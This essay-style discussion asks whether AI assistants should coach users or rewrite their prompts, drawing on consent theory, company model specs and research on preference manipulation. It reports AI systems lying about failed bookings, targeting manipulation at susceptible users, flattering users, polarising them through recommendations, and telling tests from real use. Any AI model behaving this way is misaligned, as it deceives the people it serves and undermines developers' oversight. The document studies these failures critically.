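Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverLLM* that users often don't have an answer when an assistant asks what they want, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. For example, someone asks for a personal essay and finds the draft's tone wrong, but when the assistant asks what tone she wants, she doesn't know. She realises that she wants something personal but restrained only after seeing one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

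To train assistants for such cases, Kim and colleagues built a simulated user with a tree of wishes that runs from broad ("includes an animal") to specific ("includes a tabby cat"). The simulated user can state a wish only after the assistant has asked about it directly or shown something that fits it. Showing something close to the wish also helps, as it does with people. The assistant earns a point for each wish it uncovers and loses up to one point for a reply that is too long.

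CollabLLM uncovered fewer wishes than the untrained model it was built from on all three tasks, because its training had mainly taught it to ask clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer. DiscoverLLM learned to offer contrasting options while the user was vague and to refine one option when she became specific. In creative writing, it uncovered 42.4% of the wishes that counted towards the score, compared with 38.2% for the untrained model and 37.3% for CollabLLM. In technical writing, DiscoverLLM's training did not improve the same base model's results.

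The study with 75 people weakly supports the same conclusion. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model, a difference of one person in groups of about 25. Some participants said the assistant anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

This limits the argument that the better-informed party should do the work, because at the start neither party has the information. The tenant may not know how firm she wants to be until she has seen a mild letter and a stern one. The assistant can help by drafting both, but she still has to read them and decide. Kim and colleagues assume that the user's wishes were already latent, but they concede that people who start with no direction may form their wishes from what the assistant shows them, which gives it more influence over what they end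 up wanting.

### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting prompts automatically seems to spare the user any effort. A second language model, or the same one with different instructions, can expand the prompt, and image generators routinely use this method. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter that adds detail, is on by default and can be switched off. It returns the new prompt only if the original was shorter than 30 words. In Microsoft's Azure service for DALL-E 3, developers can't switch the rewriting off, but they receive the revised prompt. OpenAI's image tool also revises prompts automatically and lets developers read the result. Whether users see the revised prompt depends on the app.

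The evidence from text chats seems at first to support this view. In conversations where users had shown dissatisfaction, Sarkar and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt that led to the bad answer. GPT-4o's answer to the new prompt was better than the original answer in about 80% of cases and worse in 19%.

But GPT-4o was also the judge, and when people compared 100 of the pairs, they rated 23% as equally good. The rewriting also did not produce the whole gain. When a small Llama model rewrote the prompts and answered them itself, it won only 36% of comparisons. When GPT-4o answered the prompts Llama had rewritten, it won 59%. A better model might have won many of these comparisons with the original prompts too.

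A more worrying problem is that rewriting a prompt can change what the user meant. Five of the researchers checked the same 100 rewrites. They had to infer what the users meant, and judged that 74% of the rewrites clearly kept the original intent, 21% kept it somewhat, and 5% did worse. Edits that only tidied the structure or cut words mostly kept it. Among software prompts, the doubtful rewrites were often those that made the request more specific or spelled out its goal, which usually means adding something the user hadn't said. Many of the other failures came from requests for explicit or otherwise inappropriate writing, which GPT-4o turned into something more acceptable. A developer may have good reasons to refuse such a request, but refusing it is different from answering another one without telling the user.

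A rewriter that adds "courteous" to every letter request might suit the tenant nine times out of ten. The tenth time, she wants a firm letter but gets a courteous one and can't see why. She may try stronger words, which the rewriter softens again, and conclude that the assistant can't write firmly. Silent rewriting can also waste skill that people already have. In one image-generation experiment, it erased 58% of the gain from a newer model.

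Defenders of adaptation can reply that the problem is that the assistant expands the request without showing the user. It could show its expanded version before using it: "A courteous letter asking your landlord for a repair. What needs repairing, and since when?" The tenant could change "courteous" to "firm" and add that the heating has been broken for three weeks. The tenant can then see the assistant's guess about tone, and the assistant asks for missing facts instead of inventing them. Promptile works roughly this way, and its users valued being able to see and change what it added.

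This seems a good answer to the worry about overriding what she meant, but it brings back some of the effort that rewriting was supposed to save, because she has to read the proposed prompt. The same calculation applies to reading it as to answering a question. If the assistant shows her a long prompt before every letter, she will probably start approving them unread. It makes more sense to show only the additions that would change the letter.

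## The view that the user should decide whether to be taught

On a third view, the developer should not decide whether the tenant puts effort into learning, either by building an assistant that coaches her or by building one that does everything for her. Coaching is legitimate only if she wants it, even if it would improve her letters.

The tenant can tell an assistant whether they have time for a lesson today, and a solicitor can tell it whether they left out the dates on purpose. The assistant can't learn either from evidence that coaching works on average.

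### Overriding a choice and informing it

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without her consent, in the belief that this will make her better off or promote her interests.

Suppose an assistant won't write the letter until the tenant has attempted a draft, because people learn more that way. This meets all three conditions for paternalism. If she had turned on a tutoring mode that works like this, the second condition would fail, because the refusal would be a service she had asked for. If the company required the draft to save on computing costs, the third condition would fail, so the refusal wouldn't be paternalism, though it may well be worse.

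Giving the tenant a tip is different from withholding her letter. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child or not in his right mind. A tip after the finished letter is like the warning, because the tenant already has what she asked for and can ignore the tip.

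Giving information can still be a little paternalistic. George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can be disrespectful if the speaker does it because he doubts that she can find or weigh them herself, and does it before she has had a chance to try. An assistant that has seen a user leave out the same facts ten times has some grounds for that doubt. The solicitor is right to be annoyed, because an assistant that sends every user the same tip has no such grounds.

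But getting an unwanted sentence of advice is much less of a problem than not getting the letter. It seems reasonable for supporters of this view to ask for clear consent before an assistant withholds help, and much less before it adds a sentence of advice.

### Three standards of consent

The strictest standard is to teach only when the user explicitly asks, as in "teach me how to do this". Such a request leaves little doubt about what the person wants, though it may be narrow. Someone who asks for help understanding one spreadsheet formula hasn't asked to learn spreadsheets in general.

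Under a weaker standard, the company turns coaching on for everyone, lets people switch it off, and treats those who leave it on as having agreed. Default pension plans have the same problem. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new staff at a large American company belonged to the pension plan when they were enrolled automatically, compared with fewer than half of those who had to sign up. If coaching followed the same pattern, the company's default would matter far more than what users wanted.

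The third standard is what the person would endorse if she had the relevant facts and time to think. It is the most flexible of the three and the easiest to abuse. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that anyone who claims to know what a person's "real" self wants can ignore what she says and coerce her in that self's name.

A user may also approve, on reflection, of whichever choice was made. A man who has spent a year learning to program may be glad he did, but if an assistant had written all his code, he might be equally glad to have spent the year on something else. In either case he would approve of what happened partly because it happened, so his approval can't settle whether the assistant should have taught him.

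The standards disagree about ordinary users:

| Standard | She asked to be taught | She never touched the setting | She turned coaching off but would regret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | Coach | Don't coach | Don't coach |
| Setting that is on until switched off | Coach | Coach | Don't coach |
| Endorsement on reflection | Coach, if she would stand by the request | Depends on a prediction about her | Coach |

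The last column is awkward for anyone who thinks the user should decide, because only the reflective standard lets an assistant overrule an actual refusal. It would be more defensible for the assistant to guess what the user would endorse only when deciding whether to raise the subject, and then to follow the user's answer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that relying on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It gives the example that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is against their interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect decisions that are the user's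 to make. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can say so but should then fix it the user's way.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) explained that it makes as many instructions as possible "guidelines", the weakest kind, to avoid being paternalistic. Users can override a guideline without mentioning it, because the model can infer what they want from context or their history. Only an explicit instruction overrides stronger defaults, such as objectivity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want these stronger defaults to drift without the user noticing.

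In the same article's example of unrequested advice, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The reply presented as good supplies the plan, while the one presented as bad first raises ethical questions. Prompting advice is a different subject, but it has the same fault when it comes before the work the user requested.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the spec on 29 October 2026. One of the spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Those aims can conflict if the tenant has chosen not to learn, because coaching her could strengthen her ability to act for herself but would go against her choice.

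OpenAI addresses this conflict most directly in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails people in cases they didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made.

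This is close to Berlin's warning, and it gives the reflective standard the limited role suggested above. Under the earlier Spec, when information was missing, the model was supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Mowshowitz reports that under the new one, the model should cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection or when it sees an opportunity they might want. An offer to teach could count as such an opportunity.

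### Someone who just wants working code

A man asks an assistant for a script that renames 400 holiday photos by the date he took them. He has never said whether he wants to learn programming.

Under either document, he should get a working script, probably with a line on how to run it. Anthropic's example fits him almost exactly. In the earlier Spec, OpenAI used a similar request to explain why it writes defaults. Without guidance, a model could reasonably reply with either a detailed explanation or only the code. OpenAI has since retired most of its detailed style guidance, and Newsroom America reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. So if he always skips the explanations, the model can shorten them without being told.

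The assistant should also consider asking what to do if two photos have the same date, because a carelessly written script could overwrite one of them. Or it could handle duplicates safely and tell him so. Either would help with the present task, whether or not he ever wants to write a script himself.

Now suppose he mentions that the script is this week's exercise in his evening Python course. He still hasn't asked for a lesson, but Claude could reasonably infer from the course that he wants to learn, and offer a hint instead of the full answer. OpenAI's passage on the angry email suggests a slightly different reply, in which the assistant mentions that writing the script himself might serve him better and then does what he says. Under either document, a sensible reply would probably be to ask whether he wants the answer or a hint.

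The companies differ mostly in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic prefers broad principles for most behaviour, on the grounds that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasises character. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The evening student is a difficult case because he may be tired, behind on his coursework, and aware that he would learn more by doing it himself.

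Neither document is a description of what the models reliably do. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Modes that people turn on

Products can also let people ask for teaching by pressing a button. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. In this mode, the assistant asks guiding questions, gives hints, divides explanations into steps and checks understanding with short quizzes. Students can switch it on or off during a conversation. Google introduced Guided Learning in Gemini about a week later. It also works through problems in steps, with open-ended questions, diagrams, videos and quizzes.

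In April 2025, Anthropic offered universities a learning mode that asks students how they would approach a problem before helping them solve it. That August, it made a learning style available to all Claude users and added two options to Claude Code, its programming tool. In one, Claude explains its choices as it works. In the other, it stops at certain points and leaves a small piece of the code for the user to write. The man with the photos would find this maddening, but the evening student might choose it.

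These modes meet the strictest standard of consent, at least when the learner is the one who turns them on. They also justify withholding an answer, which is otherwise hard to justify. But they mostly teach subjects such as algebra or programming, and the tenant doesn't know what to tell the assistant. She would have little reason to open a study mode when she wants a letter about her heating.

### When someone else chooses

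A fifteen-year-old with an essay due tomorrow will often prefer a finished essay to questions about it. Mill exempted children from his argument for individual liberty, so on his view a parent or teacher may overrule that preference. But OpenAI launched study mode without a way for parents or schools to lock it on, which left the choice to the student.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, because "teens have different developmental needs than adults". The principles are meant to give these users a safe experience suited to their age. Those needs are a good reason to treat teenagers differently, but they don't settle whether a student, a parent or a school should decide when the assistant gives the answer.

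At work, the employer often decides whether an assistant teaches its users. Under the Model Spec, instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, outrank instructions from the people using those products. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version. A firm could therefore build an assistant that makes junior programmers attempt every problem before it helps, or one that never explains anything because explanations take time. OpenAI defends giving developers wide latitude partly by saying it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. That argument is reasonable for customers, but much weaker for employees and students, who can't easily switch products because somebody else chose for them.

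Supporters of this view can accept that a school or employer may require some learning, as both did long before AI. They can still ask that the assistant tell people when a rule about teaching applies and who set it. An employee who knows that the firm has turned explanations off can at least ask for them back or learn somewhere else.

### Lessons people don't know they need

The most serious problem with this view is that people who lack a skill often don't know they lack it. More than half of users told researchers that their prompts were already sufficient. The uncoached novices in the robot-arm experiments saw their robots fail and kept adjusting the wrong thing. People in that position won't look for a lesson, so a strict rule of coaching only on request would mostly help those who already suspect they need it.

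Turning coaching on for everyone would reach users who don't know there is something to learn, but it would treat their failure to notice the setting as agreement. It would be better for the assistant to make one brief offer and drop the subject if the user declines. For example, after asking a tenant for missing dates for three separate letters, it might add, "Would you like a four-line checklist for next time?" The offer lets her know that she could learn something, and she can easily say no.

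A rough calculation shows how repeating the offer can take more time than the teaching saves. Suppose an assistant makes this offer once to 100 people, each of whom takes five seconds to read it. Five accept, and what they learn saves each of them 40 minutes over the year, after subtracting the time spent learning. Reading the offer takes the group about 8 minutes in total, and the teaching saves 200. If the assistant instead repeats the offer in each of 300 conversations a year with each person, reading it takes the group 2,500 minutes. Even if the repetition doubled the number who accept, the teaching would save only 400 minutes. The calculation also leaves out users' irritation, which probably grows with each repeat.

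For the rule to work, the assistant has to remember a refusal and interpret it sensibly. Mowshowitz summarises the new Model Spec as telling the model to adjust to a user's history without generalising too far from it. A man who says "no, just the script" ten minutes before a deadline has declined a programming lesson that day. He probably doesn't want another offer next week, but if he enrols in a course six months later, his circumstances have changed enough to justify asking again.

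Declining lessons also doesn't mean declining warnings. If his script would delete the original photos, the assistant should tell him every time, because he needs that fact to decide whether to run it. It should also tell the tenant if her letter claims a right she doesn't have.

Some people will refuse a single offer because they are busy or still don't see what they are missing, and they will go on getting worse letters than they could. Supporters of this view have to accept that. The rule also relies on the offer being honest. Telling users that "most people who skip this get poor results" would win more acceptances than a plain question, and training that rewarded acceptances would encourage an assistant to say it whether or not it was true.

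## The view that an AI should not be rewarded for changing its users

People who hold the fourth view would decide what training should reward before debating whether assistants should teach their users. An assistant trained on users' ratings can raise its score by giving better answers or by changing users so that they rate the same answers more highly. A developer who looks only at the score can't tell which has happened.

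This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the tenant has come to want only mild letters because the assistant was warm about them. If her high ratings are used to train the assistant, they reinforce the warmth that changed what she wanted.

### A path through the user

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to look for such incentives with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. In one of their examples, a program chooses posts to show a user and its score is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks in two ways:

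- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's opinions → clicks

A system that recommends posts can get more clicks by showing people posts they want to read, as its designers intended. It can also get more clicks by changing its users. Posts that stir up strong emotions may make people easier to predict, which makes it easier to show them things they will click on.

The program has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions if it can affect its score by affecting them. We can test for this by keeping the post on the screen the same but giving her the opinions that a different post would have produced. The incentive exists if that swap changes the expected number of clicks under every optimal way of choosing posts. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when the variable lies on a path from the program's decision to its score.

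An incentive requires both halves of the path. The opinions she held before she first used the program affect her clicks, but the program can't change them. What she reads at night may harm her sleep. If that never affects her clicks, the program has no incentive to keep her awake, though it may still do so as a side effect.

For an assistant, the path to worry about runs from its reply, through what the tenant wants, to her rating. We can find this path without a theory of what goes on inside the model. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it get what it is maximising, so without such a path it can't intend to change her. But the path alone doesn't prove that a system will use it. Everitt and colleagues concede that their diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, and the gain from changing people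 may be too small or too slow for training to find.

### A recommender that polarises people first

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied programs that recommend news. In a small simulation, a program learned through training to tamper with users' preferences, which they call "user tampering" when a recommender does it. They distinguish a program that could learn to tamper from one that does. A trained program tampers if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change people's preferences.

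Their program recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. One of its five simulated users starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a simplified version of an effect that some research on social media has found, in which articles from the opposing side make a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own, up to a limit of 75%.

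If this user's tastes stayed the same, she would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing articles. But suppose that showing her ten right-wing articles first is enough to shift her tastes as far as they will go. She would then click on one of those ten and 15 of the 20 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of 16 clicks.

The program learned a strategy of this kind. With both left-wing and right-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of a session finding out which side the user was on and the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side. For the rest of the session, it collected clicks on articles from the user's own side. It gave the centrist what he liked, since nothing it showed could change him. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

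The designers built the polarising effect into the simulation for the program to find, so the result is little evidence of how readily real readers change. More worryingly, repeated training still settled on polarising people even though a crude alternative earned a similar number of clicks. That alternative recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source.

### The reports that got shorter

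An assistant could change a person's taste in reports in a similar way. Suppose a charity's treasurer wants detailed reports on its accounts. The assistant writes them only moderately well, and he values them at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is much better at writing short reports. He would value those at 0.3 while he wants detail, but at 0.9 if he came to like them.

The assistant has three options. It can go on as before. It can try to shape the user's taste, for instance by presenting short reports more enthusiastically, which works 80% of the time. If that fails, it goes back to detailed reports. Or it can coach him to state which details he needs, such as the funds, the months and the comparison with last year's budget. This coaching raises the value of its detailed reports to 0.8.

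Shaping scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 when judged by the preferences he ends up with, but 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 when judged by the ones he started with. Coaching scores 0.8 either way because it doesn't change his preferences.

| What the assistant does | Score by his final preferences | Score by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on as before | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapes his taste | 0.84 | 0.36 |
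| Coaches him to state the detail he wants | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An assistant trained on his final approval would therefore learn to shape him, even though coaching scores nearly as well by his final preferences and more than twice as well by his original ones. The more persuasive the assistant is, the better shaping scores by his final preferences and the worse it scores by his original ones. If shaping succeeds with probability p, the scores are 0.6 + 0.3p and 0.6 − 0.3p respectively. Shaping beats coaching by his final preferences when p is above 2/3.

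### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give this problem a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function vary with θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change θ as well as the world. A developer must decide which value of θ to use for the score, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

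In the paper's main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob values this at −100. After one exposure he is a conspiracy theorist and values each further exposure at 100. If the AI's score is the sum of the values Bob gives each exposure at the time, it is zero after two exposures and positive after three, so over any period longer than two steps the highest-scoring plan is to expose him every time. Bob would never have agreed to this plan beforehand, even though he would never want it to stop once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

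Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or forbids too much. Five of them are enough to show the difficulty:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step in which to act |
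| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| The person's as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't get credit for helping him think better than he would have alone |
| The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the development of his preferences unchanged | In most of the examples, the AI may do nothing at all |

Scoring by the original preferences seems the safest of these, but it still leaves some incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry, which changes his preferences, and then keep him at it while he is miserable.

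They see standard RLHF as close to scoring by final judgement, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them. Recommenders trained on clicks are closer to scoring at each moment.

Scoring an assistant over a longer period doesn't reliably help either. Misleading headlines win clicks but later lose readers' trust, so a system scored over a longer period has less reason to use them. But a longer period also gives slow influence time to raise the score. Suppose shaping the treasurer takes two short reports that he dislikes, scoring 0.3 each, before the average rises to 0.84. Coaching has the higher total score until the 27th report, when the totals are equal, and shaping has the higher total from the 28th onwards. With weekly reports, an assistant would score higher by coaching him if it were scored over a month, but by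 changing him if it were scored over a year.

### Training on simulated approval

Those cases are small enough to solve by hand. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn such behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked with users played by other language models, which gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on that feedback, then repeated the conversations and training until the ratings stopped improving.

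Simulated users discussed a personal problem, tried to book something with a tool that failed, asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. The researchers generated 128,000 starting points in 28 variants. In each of the four settings, some bad behaviour would please the user. For example, a user who couldn't see that a booking had failed was happier if the assistant said it had succeeded.

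When every user rewarded such behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage people's harmful wishes, lie about bookings, leave out the risks of things people were considering, and agree with extreme political opinions. It did almost none of this before training, although it already tended to agree with people about politics.

It is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards bad behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only a small share of users susceptible in the conversations about personal problems. These users' background details implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and behaved harmfully with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model still did this when the background details didn't present the susceptible users as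 gullible.

The safeguards tested worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

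No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They concede that one setting was unrealistic, because simulated users who took harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the assistant highly. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more manipulation than training over one or two. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often deployed assistants manipulate people, but it does show that a small group of users who reward the wrong behavior can be enough to make an assistant manipulative, and that an average across all users can hide what happens to that group.

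### What happened with real users

Evidence from a real product came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the main reward.

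The GPT-4o case confirmed that ratings from real users can push a widely used model towards telling people what they like to hear. The model was too agreeable with everyone, whereas Williams and colleagues found targeting, and no one showed that it had changed what users wanted. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do much less about the treasurer, who after half a year is sincerely satisfied with his short reports.

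*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar reward built from the "Love" reactions that users give to replies. Across ten past updates, the reward's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. These reactions were also associated with users staying longer, but people may also stay longer because their tastes have shifted to suit the product. The paper recommends combining this reward with separate checks on helpfulness, facts, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mostly favour a positive tone.

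Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, using an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

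In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got thumbs up more often than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and supplies the reward during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher. Some people who sent messages the assistant had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The tenant could also come to regret a letter she was delighted with on the day.

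These ratings don't show that the assistant changed anyone, and Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply like to defer. Even then, training on approval would be a problem, because it would reward the assistant for encouraging people to defer.

### Leaving the change out of the score

One remedy is to stop rewarding the system for changing its users. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding their recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, based on the user's preferences as they were before the recommender influenced them. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. To make sure the predictions reflect the user's original preferences, they propose training the predictive model on how people respond to posts one at a time rather than after a long series.

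Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. A user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would still see little about it. To keep the model current, the developer has to distinguish changes that would have happened anyway from those the program caused, and nobody yet knows how to do that well.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the remedy. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective gives a system credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To compute the score, the designer replaces the delicate part with an estimate of how it would have been under some default behaviour.

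Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designer computes the score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, an assistant with this objective would have no reason to make a treasurer prefer short reports, but it could start writing them if he came to prefer them on his own.

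This approach also makes room for coaching. An assistant's reply can affect later ratings through the user in at least two ways:

- reply → what she knows about asking → her next prompt → rating
- reply → what she wants → rating

A developer could reward an assistant for changing a user's skill but not for changing her wishes. Farquhar and colleagues did something comparable in a simulated recommender, where they protected users' preferences but let the program build loyalty by giving good recommendations. All three versions of their method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably affecting loyalty.

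The simulated users' interests still drifted, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them more because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive protects people only if the system's ordinary behaviour is harmless to them. An assistant that happens to write mild letters best may still lead the tenant to prefer them.

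The two paths are also harder to separate in conversation than in theory. "Tell me which funds you want covered" teaches the treasurer to ask, while "Good reports fit on one page" sounds like the same kind of tip but changes what he wants. The designer also has to estimate what the treasurer would have wanted without the assistant, and people's wishes are hard to observe. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish the effect of each path, so the estimate depends on further assumptions.

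### How far the argument goes

Taken literally, a rule against rewarding an AI for changing its users would also forbid rewarding it for teaching them anything. A student who pays for a tutor, for example, wants to be changed. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in their influence. The argument works better against one particular objective, which rewards the system when people come to approve of what it already does well. An assistant trained without that objective can still coach, but its developer has to ask for coaching explicitly, because the reward would not otherwise produce it.

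A more difficult objection is that original preferences can be mistaken. The treasurer may want detail only because nobody has ever given him a good short report. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, which a therapy chatbot trained on his preferences at that time would encourage. Protecting a person's first opinion from all influence would also protect any mistake in it. If the treasurer chooses the short report after someone shows him both kinds and explains what the short one leaves out, his change of mind deserves respect, though the assistant should not have had a stake in his choice.

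That reply depends on telling a good change of mind from a bad one, and the original and final scores aren't enough to do that. A man who lost interest in his charity's accounts and one who learned to read them faster could have the same scores. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with Bob. They could make the influence seem desirable by changing the story but not the mathematics. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, so developers have no agreed standard to apply.

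Forbidding all influence wouldn't work either, because even asking the treasurer which funds matter to him may change how he thinks about them. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose allowing influence if the person would judge the result at least as good as having no AI at all, under every set of preferences he might come to have. Shaping fails this test because it scores 0.36 by the treasurer's original preferences, while going on as before scores 0.6. (Strictly, the test compares shaping with having no assistant, but the example doesn't give a value for that.) Coaching passes if a treasurer who had come to like short reports would still prefer a good detailed report to a mediocre one, which seems likely. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The test is good for finding coaching that hardly anyone could object to, but it is too strict to decide every case.

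### Who sets the aim of coaching, and who checks it

If users' later approval can't be used to decide what an assistant should teach them, someone has to decide another way, and for the treasurer's own reports the obvious person is the treasurer. Before any coaching, he could write down what the reports are for: "I need to see which funds are overspent so that I can warn the trustees." Someone who hasn't been coached, or a separate model, could then judge later reports against that sentence. He should be free to rewrite it at any time, but the assistant should not score higher because he did. Otherwise the assistant would gain by getting him to lower his standards.

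The developer still has to set limits on what assistants may teach, because individual users can't see how a tip affects thousands of others. It is safe to teach users which facts any competent helper would need, but not to teach them to be content with whatever is easy or inexpensive for the model to produce. A company that saves money on short reports is badly placed to judge such lessons alone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own aims gradually become its users' wishes, which it then appears merely to serve.

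Outsiders therefore need to check how the assistant behaves, but they can miss bad behaviour if they sample too few users. If an assistant behaves badly with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. A sample of 300 would miss them less than 1% of the time, but the reviewer must also recognise the behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the models they used as judges often missed the subtler kinds. They also point out that a reviewer needs conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

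Reviewers should measure what happens to people as well as what the model writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does both, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It records how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and decisions change, with real stakes for some decisions. To evaluate coaching the same way, reviewers would record the lessons and compare what people want before and after them.

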